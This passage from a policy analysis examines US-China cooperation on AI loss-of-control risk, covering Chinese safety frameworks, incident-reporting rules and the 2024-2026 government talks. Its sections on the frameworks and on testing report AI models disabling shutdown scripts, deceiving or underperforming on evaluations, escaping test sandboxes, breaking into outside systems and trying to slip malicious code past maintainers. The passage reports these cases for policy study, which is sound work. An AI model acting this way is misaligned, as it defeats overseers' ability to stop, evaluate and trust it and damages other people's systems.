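But the Chinese version also has a weakness. Its main target is a company executive, and the American president disagreed with him. Trump said "very negative forces" had exaggerated the danger, and he rejected calls for a slowdown. If American safety talk were a government plan to contain China, Trump would be unlikely to oppose it.

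McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, but he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. This argument is harder to refute because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. However, his evidence is mostly about agreements that would limit China's AI capabilities. China could respond to a warning about a runaway AI without slowing its own development or letting inspectors into its laboratories. For example, a government that refused every arms-control treaty could still shut down a server that was attacking its own banks.

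### Self-interest without trust

Beall agrees with much of McGuire's description. His Chinese counterparts also raised export controls before asking to talk about managing risk. But he thinks the two countries can cooperate if they agree on a "competition floor". The United States would compete as hard as it could and tighten its controls above the floor, while the two governments would coordinate below it on only two dangers: the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI. A threat from a Chinese company endangers Beijing too, so Beijing would have a reason to take part "even when there is no trust".

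Beall wanted only two things from the May summit: one sentence acknowledging shared risk, and a named official on each side with the power to work out the details.

Some former officials value talks for what Washington can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said the talks show where China is going with AI and "what are their successes and failures" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This reason for talking holds even if the ulterior-motive view is entirely correct, because Washington can also learn from what a rival evades.

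Other proposals try to limit what each side gives away:

- Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. He wouldn't begin by negotiating what each side must disclose.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants technical exchanges on problems both countries have, such as how to build a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that will really hold a model, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.
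- MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose swapping good technical practice without negotiating an agreement, and keeping export controls off the agenda.
- Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that safety data is hard to separate from data useful for building better models. The two countries could therefore agree on how to test models and keep the results to themselves.

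In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body partly modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for incident warnings, and review incidents afterwards. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit.

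The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has made a similar case. Steven Kelly of the institute travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with Beall and Elmgren in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) call making common cause on the danger "a strategic choice", not a concession. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, though they had gone there to argue for one. After the September summit, Kelly and two other colleagues argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the governments needed to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis occurred.

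Expectations are generally low. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, titled its pre-summit analysis *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but used the rest of the title to warn readers against counting them out.

Some people who are suspicious of the other side support the self-interest view. Huang Jingyang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, sees Amodei's proposal as a fight over who defines AI safety. He still thinks the two countries could exchange voluntary notices about misuse and abnormal incidents, and let their scientists meet. Even McGuire would accept a dialogue that covered only safety.

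The main objection is that self-interest gives each government a reason to attend talks but also to withhold information. Chu mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read that might well decide not to send the best engineers. Chan's use of public information would avoid this problem at first, but the useful facts in an emergency are likely to be secret.

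Elly Rostoum, also of the Center for European Policy Analysis, gives another reason for doubt. In the mid-2010s the two countries agreed to stop hacking each other, and she considers that deal "pretty much gone", so even narrow deals can collapse. But the cyber deal required each government to give up something useful, whereas neither wants a runaway AI on its servers. A self-interested government would act on a warning about one if it could tell that the warning was true.

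### A warning that may be a trick

Suppose China receives an urgent message from the United States that a runaway AI is operating in several Chinese data centres and China should shut them down. The message may be true. It may also be a trick to disrupt Chinese computing or to watch how China responds. The following numbers are invented, and they measure China's losses in arbitrary units:

- Shutting down the data centres costs 10, whether the warning is true or not.
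- If the warning is true and China ignores it, China loses 100. Shutting down reduces this damage to 20, so it saves 80.
- If the warning is a trick and China shuts down, it loses another 30 because it has revealed its defences.
- Ignoring a trick costs nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true. If China shuts down, its expected loss is 10 + 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 40 − 10*p*. If it ignores the warning, its expected loss is 100*p*. Shutting down is better when 40 − 10*p* is less than 100*p*, so *p* must be above 40/110, or about 36%.

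More generally, if responding costs *c*, saves *b* when the warning is true, and loses a further *t* when it is a trick, the threshold is

*p\** = (*c* + *t*) / (*b* + *t*).

The three views put different numbers into this formula. Again, all of them are invented:

| View | Chance the warning is true (*p*) | Damage avoided (*b*) | Cost of responding (*c*) | Extra loss from a trick (*t*) | Threshold (*p\**) | Result |
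|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | 80% | 80 | 10 | 30 | 36% | Shut down |
| Ulterior motive | 30% | 80 | 10 | 150 | 70% | Ignore |
| Self-interest | 30% | 60 | 2 | 4 | 9% | Make a limited check |

Someone who holds the shared-danger view thinks the sender has little reason to lie, so *p* is high. With *p* at 80%, China would shut down the data centres even if a trick could do as much harm as the sceptic fears. The sceptic thinks a trick is more likely and more harmful.

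The self-interest view works even with the sceptic's *p*, because it starts with a smaller request. China could first inspect its own logs and isolate a few suspicious machines, which takes little effort and reveals little. This may prevent less damage than a full shutdown, because the AI has longer to spread, but it is worth doing even if the warning is probably false. If the check finds something, *p* rises and China can do more.

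Higher stakes also lower the threshold. If responding to a true warning would avert a catastrophe and save 10,000 instead of 80, the threshold in the original example would fall to about 0.4%. China would then have to shut down its data centres on almost anyone's word. That would encourage people to pass off false alarms as catastrophes, so a sensible government would want evidence of the stakes as well as of the escape.

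The same formula applies to Russia. Putin's fear that foreigners could press a button and stop everything amounts to a very large *t*. Sharing Washington's worries about AI wouldn't reduce it, but letting Russian engineers inspect the machines might.

The example leaves out honest mistakes, which would waste a response without helping an enemy. It also omits the sender's decision whether to admit that its system has escaped.

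### What each view predicts

The views can be tested against what governments do:

| | Shared danger | Ulterior motive | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China's domestic rules** | Binding duties to test for loss of control and keep a way to stop a system, even when they slow Chinese companies down | Strict rules on content and foreign dependence, with most warnings about loss of control in texts for foreigners | Duties that protect China's own networks, with little concern for harm abroad |
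| **US–China talks** | Technical experts attend, and meetings continue through quarrels over chips and Taiwan | Chip controls take over the agenda, or one side cancels to make a point | Meetings continue while they stay narrow, and produce contacts and procedures but no limits on AI development |
| **Nuclear commitments** | Promises of human control become more detailed and more states join | Governments repeat promises that cost them nothing and avoid details | Each state keeps humans in charge for its own safety, and reveals little about how |
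| **Incident handling** | Prompt warnings, including embarrassing ones | Silence, propaganda, or help in exchange for concessions | Warnings when the sender is also in danger or expects a favour in return, with as few facts as possible |

Promises about nuclear weapons are a weak test, because a general statement that humans should decide is consistent with all three views. Domestic rules are a better test of whether the concern is a pretext, since a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to burden its own companies. But strict domestic rules would fit either of the other two views.

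The best test of whether a government fears the technology itself or is acting out of self-interest would be how it responded to a runaway AI that threatened only the other country. A government that feared the technology would want to help stop it anywhere, while a self-interested one would first ask what it could expect in return.

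## Whether China's domestic rules match its warnings

China's binding AI rules don't match its warnings about loss of control. The rules mostly cover content and data, while the most detailed warnings are in a framework that no company has to follow. The gap has narrowed since 2024, and it exists partly because nobody has good tests for loss of control yet.

Rules that delay Chinese companies or cost them money are the best test of official concern, but voluntary standards are also some evidence, because Chinese regulators often make them mandatory.

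### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken out of test environments |
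| **Main countermeasures** | Registration of systems above a threshold of computing power and reasoning ability | Human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, plus an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents |
| **Legal force** | None | None | None, but regulators may use it as a benchmark |

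China Daily interviewed Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The 2024 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* said only that a power-seeking AI could not be ruled out in future, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes things that have reportedly happened. It still mentions AI escaping human control among the wider effects on society, but it now treats much of the problem as a defect of models themselves. It lists unauthorised behaviour next to false answers and weak safeguards, the kind of defects that engineers are expected to find and fix.

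Version 3.0 covers four dangers that bear directly on loss of control:

- **Recursive self-improvement.** The preface describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms improve themselves. The drafters ask for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed human prediction and control.
- **Deception.** A model may mislead its evaluators or hide what it can do. According to industry reports that the drafters cite, some models noticed they were being tested and then deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done.
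- **Resistance to shutdown.** Some models reportedly refused an instruction to stop, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish their task.
- **Containment failure.** Some models trying to improve their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it. The drafters add that an agent with a legitimate task could start a cyberattack on its own initiative, and that in a severe case there might be no warning.

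The drafters don't name any models. The shutdown case resembles tests of OpenAI's o3 that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, and the break-out resembles the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. These problems aren't limited to foreign models, though a Chinese reader could get that impression. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

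Two other passages show priorities that compete with these worries. The statement of principles makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and the list of safety risks includes other countries using export controls to cut China off from chips and software. Chinese diplomats make the same complaint abroad. Its appearance in a domestic technical document makes it harder to dismiss as a mere bargaining position.

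### Who the framework is for

There is some reason to think the warnings were mainly for foreigners, which would make them poor evidence of what Beijing fears. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 supplied its own English text.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) nevertheless concludes that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. The CAC had it released during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Earlier work had led to standards for labelling AI-generated content, which were already in force. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0, and they would have had little reason to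 help write a document aimed mainly at diplomats.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 launched version 3.0 at the same domestic event. The launch was on 14 September, about ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump, so someone involved probably had a foreign audience in mind as well. On balance, Sheehan and Singer seem right, and this counts against the simplest form of the ulterior-motive view.

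### What the law requires before release

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. These requirements can delay a public release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August.

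TC260's testing document of February 2024 requires providers to assess their models with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these risks concern "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. The document became a recommended national standard in 2025.

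These tests cover only what a model says. A model could refuse every forbidden question about Tiananmen and still break out of its sandbox when run as an agent with access to tools. The tests were designed for chatbots, so leaving out a model's actions was reasonable in 2023, but it is a serious omission now.

The Interim Measures also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public. The OpenAI models were undergoing internal tests when they broke into Hugging Face. A Chinese company in the same position would not have had to file anything under these rules, even though an internal model can do damage before its release.

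China's 2023 rules on ethics review come closer to addressing loss of control, and they apply to research as well as products. They require outside experts to conduct a second review of highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. That wording suits a self-driving car or a medical system better than a general-purpose coding agent, and an ethics review isn't a technical test, but the rules do treat autonomy as a danger in its own right.

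The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revision as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The law does not address loss of control, though future regulations on the subject might cite its general wording.

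In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more specific joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are the clearest instruction on loss of control that Chinese regulators have given to companies. But such guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own, and an instruction to get better at intervening is hard to enforce because any improvement would satisfy it.

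### Reporting an incident

Measures that took effect in November 2025 legally require network operators in China to report cybersecurity incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The duty to report depends on the damage to networks, data or services, regardless of its cause.

A runaway AI that disabled a Chinese bank would therefore have to be reported, even though the rules weren't written with it in mind. An AI that escaped from a laboratory and did no visible damage probably wouldn't have to be, although an early report would be most useful in that case because there might still be time to find the copies. The measures require reports only to Chinese authorities, so a foreign government would learn of an incident only if Beijing chose to share the information.

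TC260 published separate, voluntary guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. They classify and grade AI security incidents and describe how to respond, but Concordia AI found that they don't explicitly address risks specific to the most advanced models.

The national emergency plan covers a broad category of AI security incidents, which could include an escaped model. It directs officials to prepare but doesn't impose tests on developers. If officials have exercises or technical procedures specifically for a runaway AI, they haven't made them public.

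Some Chinese officials have been fairly open about the gaps. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, another expert described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The effectiveness of such a system depends on the quality of its tests.

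Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, gave the franker account in *AI越界警示* (2026), published by Xinhua's daily newspaper. Hu, who had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement on deceptive AI, reported that in CAICT's own tests some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu thought China still needed to improve its methods for assessing laboratory testing, high-risk autonomy and models already in use. To make sure safety requirements were applied in practice, Hu wanted independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, repeat tests whenever a developer added tools or permissions, and better incident reporting. That someone at the ministry's own research body proposed these steps suggests that Chinese companies were not yet required to take them.

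Hu also thought the evidence didn't show that AI was generally out of control. Some of the models had run without the safeguards built into the versions ordinary users get, and fetching test answers from the internet is much less serious than breaking into a company.

### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these with the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reached them. Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies are a small share of the industry. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly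 1,000 large language models in China. But most of those models are presumably too weak to pose much risk of escape, so the main concern is whether the strongest developers keep their promises.

The best Chinese attempt to specify dangerous capabilities is the 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory ran its first round of tests in July 2025, and none of the 18 models reached the red zone. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and for strategic deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow.

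Those results are now old. On 12 August 2026, Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Its monitoring covers both Chinese and foreign models, so the finding is not specific to China. Still, Chinese researchers publish such results in China with no apparent interference, and they launched the latest version of the monitoring platform at the government's AI conference in Shanghai.

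Chinese models are also getting better at recognising tests. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu using scenarios that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, over a few months, the models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to nearly the American level. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it, but a good result becomes less reassuring, on content tests as much as on tests for loss of control.

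The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against dangerous AI, graded seven companies' safety practices in July 2025. It gave the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, while the best company, Anthropic, got a C+. No company scored above a D on planning for existential risks. The institute conceded that its criteria rewarded kinds of disclosure that are less common among Chinese companies, and that China relies more on regulation than on companies' own policies. The second allowance is a bit generous for loss of control, because Chinese regulation hardly covers it.

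### The American comparison

American developers publish more about safety than Chinese ones. Google DeepMind released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and updated it the following April. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the September version as expanding the range of risks covered and refining how the company assesses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar documents. No Chinese company has been publishing anything as detailed for as long, which is one reason outsiders rate Chinese companies lower.

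But publishing a framework didn't prevent the incidents of summer 2026. Guangming Daily's *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (2026) reports that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that one of its models had interfered with another company's systems during testing. It also reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI and Anthropic models, they took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 violations in total. In the worst case, a model tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code.

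American law has a limited advantage over China's. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nothing in the Chinese measures is as specific about loss of control. But China's reporting deadline is far shorter, at one to four hours, and a runaway AI could spread a long way in 15 days.

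China does not have detailed, binding rules on every aspect of loss of control, but neither does the United States. A fairer criticism is that China's national regulator has strong powers over AI companies but has so far used them mostly for other purposes.

### Warning about control while giving the models away

Chinese leaders call for both human control and open source without discussing the conflict between them. TC260 does acknowledge the conflict. In version 2.0 it warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy "unsatisfying" because it amounted to assessing the spread of flaws more carefully. In version 3.0 the drafters added that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair all its copies at once.

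This undermines TC260's own countermeasure of one-click control, which works only if the person with the button controls the servers.

The Chinese argument for openness is better than this might suggest. Outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas the makers of closed models, according to the framework, set safety rules that outsiders can't see or audit. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents got loose and broke into Hugging Face, the American company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. The Guangming Daily article also credits GLM-5.2 with blocking the attack, but a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times mentions only the forensic work and is safer to rely on.

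Another argument for strong domestic open models is that they are insurance if a rival owns the best closed ones. This security concern has little to do with escaped AI. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Guangming Daily that in the age of AI, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, though she added that a serious accident could destroy public trust and set back development.

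These arguments are strongest for models that are useful to defenders but couldn't sustain themselves if they escaped. They get weaker as models improve. An open model good enough to investigate a break-in is probably also good at carrying one out, and at some level of ability the harm from one unrecoverable copy would outweigh the benefit of many helpful ones. Chinese officials haven't said where that level is. Zhipu may be starting to look for it, since Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model, but the developer loses some users in the meantime.

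Rapid adoption creates a similar tension. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) supports this push and argues that safety has to be built into it. But the government has set numerical targets for spreading agents and none for how reliably people can stop them. Zheng Youde defends the general approach in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026). He thinks that breaches in tests justify tighter control of the behaviour observed, but not a halt to research, and that slow adoption also has drawbacks. His position is sensible if regulators do tighten control.

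### What a costly rule would look like

China's content regulation shows how Beijing acts when it is seriously worried about AI. It made companies wait for approval, told them what to test and gave regulators the power to punish them. It accepted these burdens on Chinese developers in 2023, when they were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. It has not done the same for loss of control, which may mean that Chinese leaders care much less about it. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth.

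The main objection is that content is easier to test than loss of control. A regulator can write 2,000 questions and count the refusals, but no one has an equally good test for whether a model would evade its operators, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. A premature rule might force companies to spend money on meaningless certificates. This seems a good explanation for why China has no mandatory tests for loss of control, but it doesn't explain why companies have no duty to report when a model has broken out of a sandbox, or to keep a working way of shutting down an internal model. Regulators could require both without waiting for better science, and neither would slow companies down very much.

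The evidence best fits the self-interest view of China's motives. The binding rules protect Chinese networks and the party's control over information, and the newer guidance is mainly about agents that attack or misuse computer systems. Those interests would give China good reason to act against a runaway AI on its own servers. The rules and guidance are weaker evidence that China would warn others about a Chinese model that was causing trouble only abroad.

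China's rules on loss of control could change fairly quickly. Labelling of AI-generated content went from TC260's plans to enforceable rules in about a year, although the party already had its own reasons to want labelling. Work on loss of control is following a similar course more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and AI guardrails. It also reports that Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, now chairs a standards group and wants it to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results. In August, foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If that legislation requires developers to report escapes from internal testing, or to delay open release of a model that fails a control test,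 it will be much better evidence that China fears loss of control than the three frameworks together.

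## What the US–China government talks have produced, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the warning channel worked or that the talks promised for November had taken place. The agreement is still an improvement on 2025, when the two governments held no official AI talks.

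The US and Chinese governments have started a dialogue (step 2 of the five steps of cooperation) and promised to give notice of incidents (step 3). Neither has disclosed any exchange of technical facts about an incident (step 4) or any joint action to stop one (step 5).

| Meeting | Result on AI | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One exchange of views, no joint text | 2, but only once |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders agree that their governments should talk | A promise of 2 |
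| Trade talks in the United States, September 2026 | First AI talks under Trump; Washington proposes incident alerts | 2, with a proposal for 3 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Agreement on the US–China AI dialogue and the incident channel | A promise of regular 2, and of 3 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders speak in favour of cooperation | No new step |

### Geneva, May 2024

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

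Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a "mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

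The mismatch may have been smaller than that. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the CAC and the industry ministry among the supporting agencies on the Chinese side. Both could give orders to a Chinese AI company in an emergency, so their presence was useful, but supporting agencies don't set the agenda. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like the old climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risk.

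Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint text. The White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and it objected sternly to American "restrictions and suppression" (限制打压) of China over AI. Neither account mentioned AI escaping human control, although six months earlier both governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to it in mild terms.

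American officials had announced before the meeting that their technology controls were not negotiable, so Chinese diplomats can't have had much hope of changing them in Geneva and were probably putting a complaint on the record. McGuire's claim that the Chinese side spent its time on chip controls may be right, but the public accounts confirm only that the subject came up.

The Geneva talks never had a second round. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency. Asia Society attributes its end mainly to how the American side had staffed it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that someone who briefed Trump's incoming team urged it to keep the talks going, but found it more laissez-faire about AI and not very interested.

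Those explanations apply to 2025 but not to the rest of 2024. Biden's officials held no second round in the eight months they had left after Geneva. Beijing may have wanted to wait for the American election, though this is a guess.

### The route back, May to September 2026

Trump's officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* attributes this to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, the two sides quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it had in other areas.

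Concern about one model, Mythos, brought the Trump administration back to the talks after general warnings about AI had failed to. This gives some support to the shared-danger view. But the main worry about Mythos was probably that people would use it for hacking, and a government can worry a lot about hacking without thinking much about loss of control.

At the Beijing summit, the two leaders agreed only to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His short statement gave no date, agenda or lead agency for the dialogue.

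The first meeting took four months to arrange. In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. They have not published any agreed terms.

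Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on the weekend before the summit. The agenda included AI, tariffs, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of the trade truce. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the AI part the first dialogue on the subject "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva, but not under that mechanism.

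*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system at these talks for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The proposal followed up on the White House's interest in May in a line of communication for AI. Washington's role fits a little awkwardly with the view that China is the side pressing for cooperation. Chinese officials had called for early warning and emergency response many times, but in general terms and mostly at international meetings.

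### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's readout, carried by Yicai, he told Trump at the White House on the 24th that the two countries competed but had even more room to cooperate, and that they shouldn't be "guarding against each other" (相互设防). The phrase was probably a mild reference to technology controls. He asked for joint efforts against the misuse of AI, and for humans to keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the dialogue should continue.

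Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from that list next to China's official English text. The two passages have nearly the same structure, so officials presumably negotiated them together, but they differ in four places.

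| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text doesn't. Researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a bank was not an "SI incident". American officials are unlikely to read their own president's term so narrowly.

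A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese one. Sputnik's Chinese service went further and translated the American deadline as "before November" (11月前). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

The difference between "established" and "establishment" matters less and may be stylistic. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the talks between Bessent and He as the first. For the channel, both texts use the weaker wording that the countries had *agreed to establish* it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

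At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The memorandum could also matter for AI, because officers would be the first to notice a runaway system on military networks.

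### What each side thinks the agreement is part of

Two days after the summit texts appeared, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had changed its position. China had long wanted broad international rules for AI, the reporter said, but the new arrangement looked like Washington's narrower idea, which focused on safety and warnings. According to Sputnik, Guo replied that China was willing to keep in touch with Washington through the dialogue, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing thus treats the deal with Washington as an addition to its UN policy.

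Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The two governments can run a line for warning each other about an escaped model without agreeing on the UN's role. The disagreement would matter if the model were also running in Brazil, Germany and Russia. China would probably want a multilateral body to take part in the response, and the Trump administration would want to call each government itself. Direct calls may well be faster in the first hours, but they would leave out any government the administration didn't think to call.

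### Is the incident channel working?

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and ambassador to Washington, said in early October that he understood the channel was working. He is well connected in both capitals, so his remark deserves some weight, but the later evidence mostly suggests it was not.

Bessent discussed the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him as saying that the two sides had agreed to create it. Sputnik's Chinese-language report of the speech says Washington and Beijing were still setting it up (正在建立). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an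 alert.

These accounts can be reconciled. Bessent and He have negotiated with each other repeatedly, and their offices can reach each other quickly. Rudd may have meant a contact of this kind, which would be enough to pass on a message that something had gone wrong. For a runaway AI, though, whoever takes the call needs to be available at any hour, understand a technical warning, and know which agency can act on it. There is no sign that either government had arranged this by mid-November.

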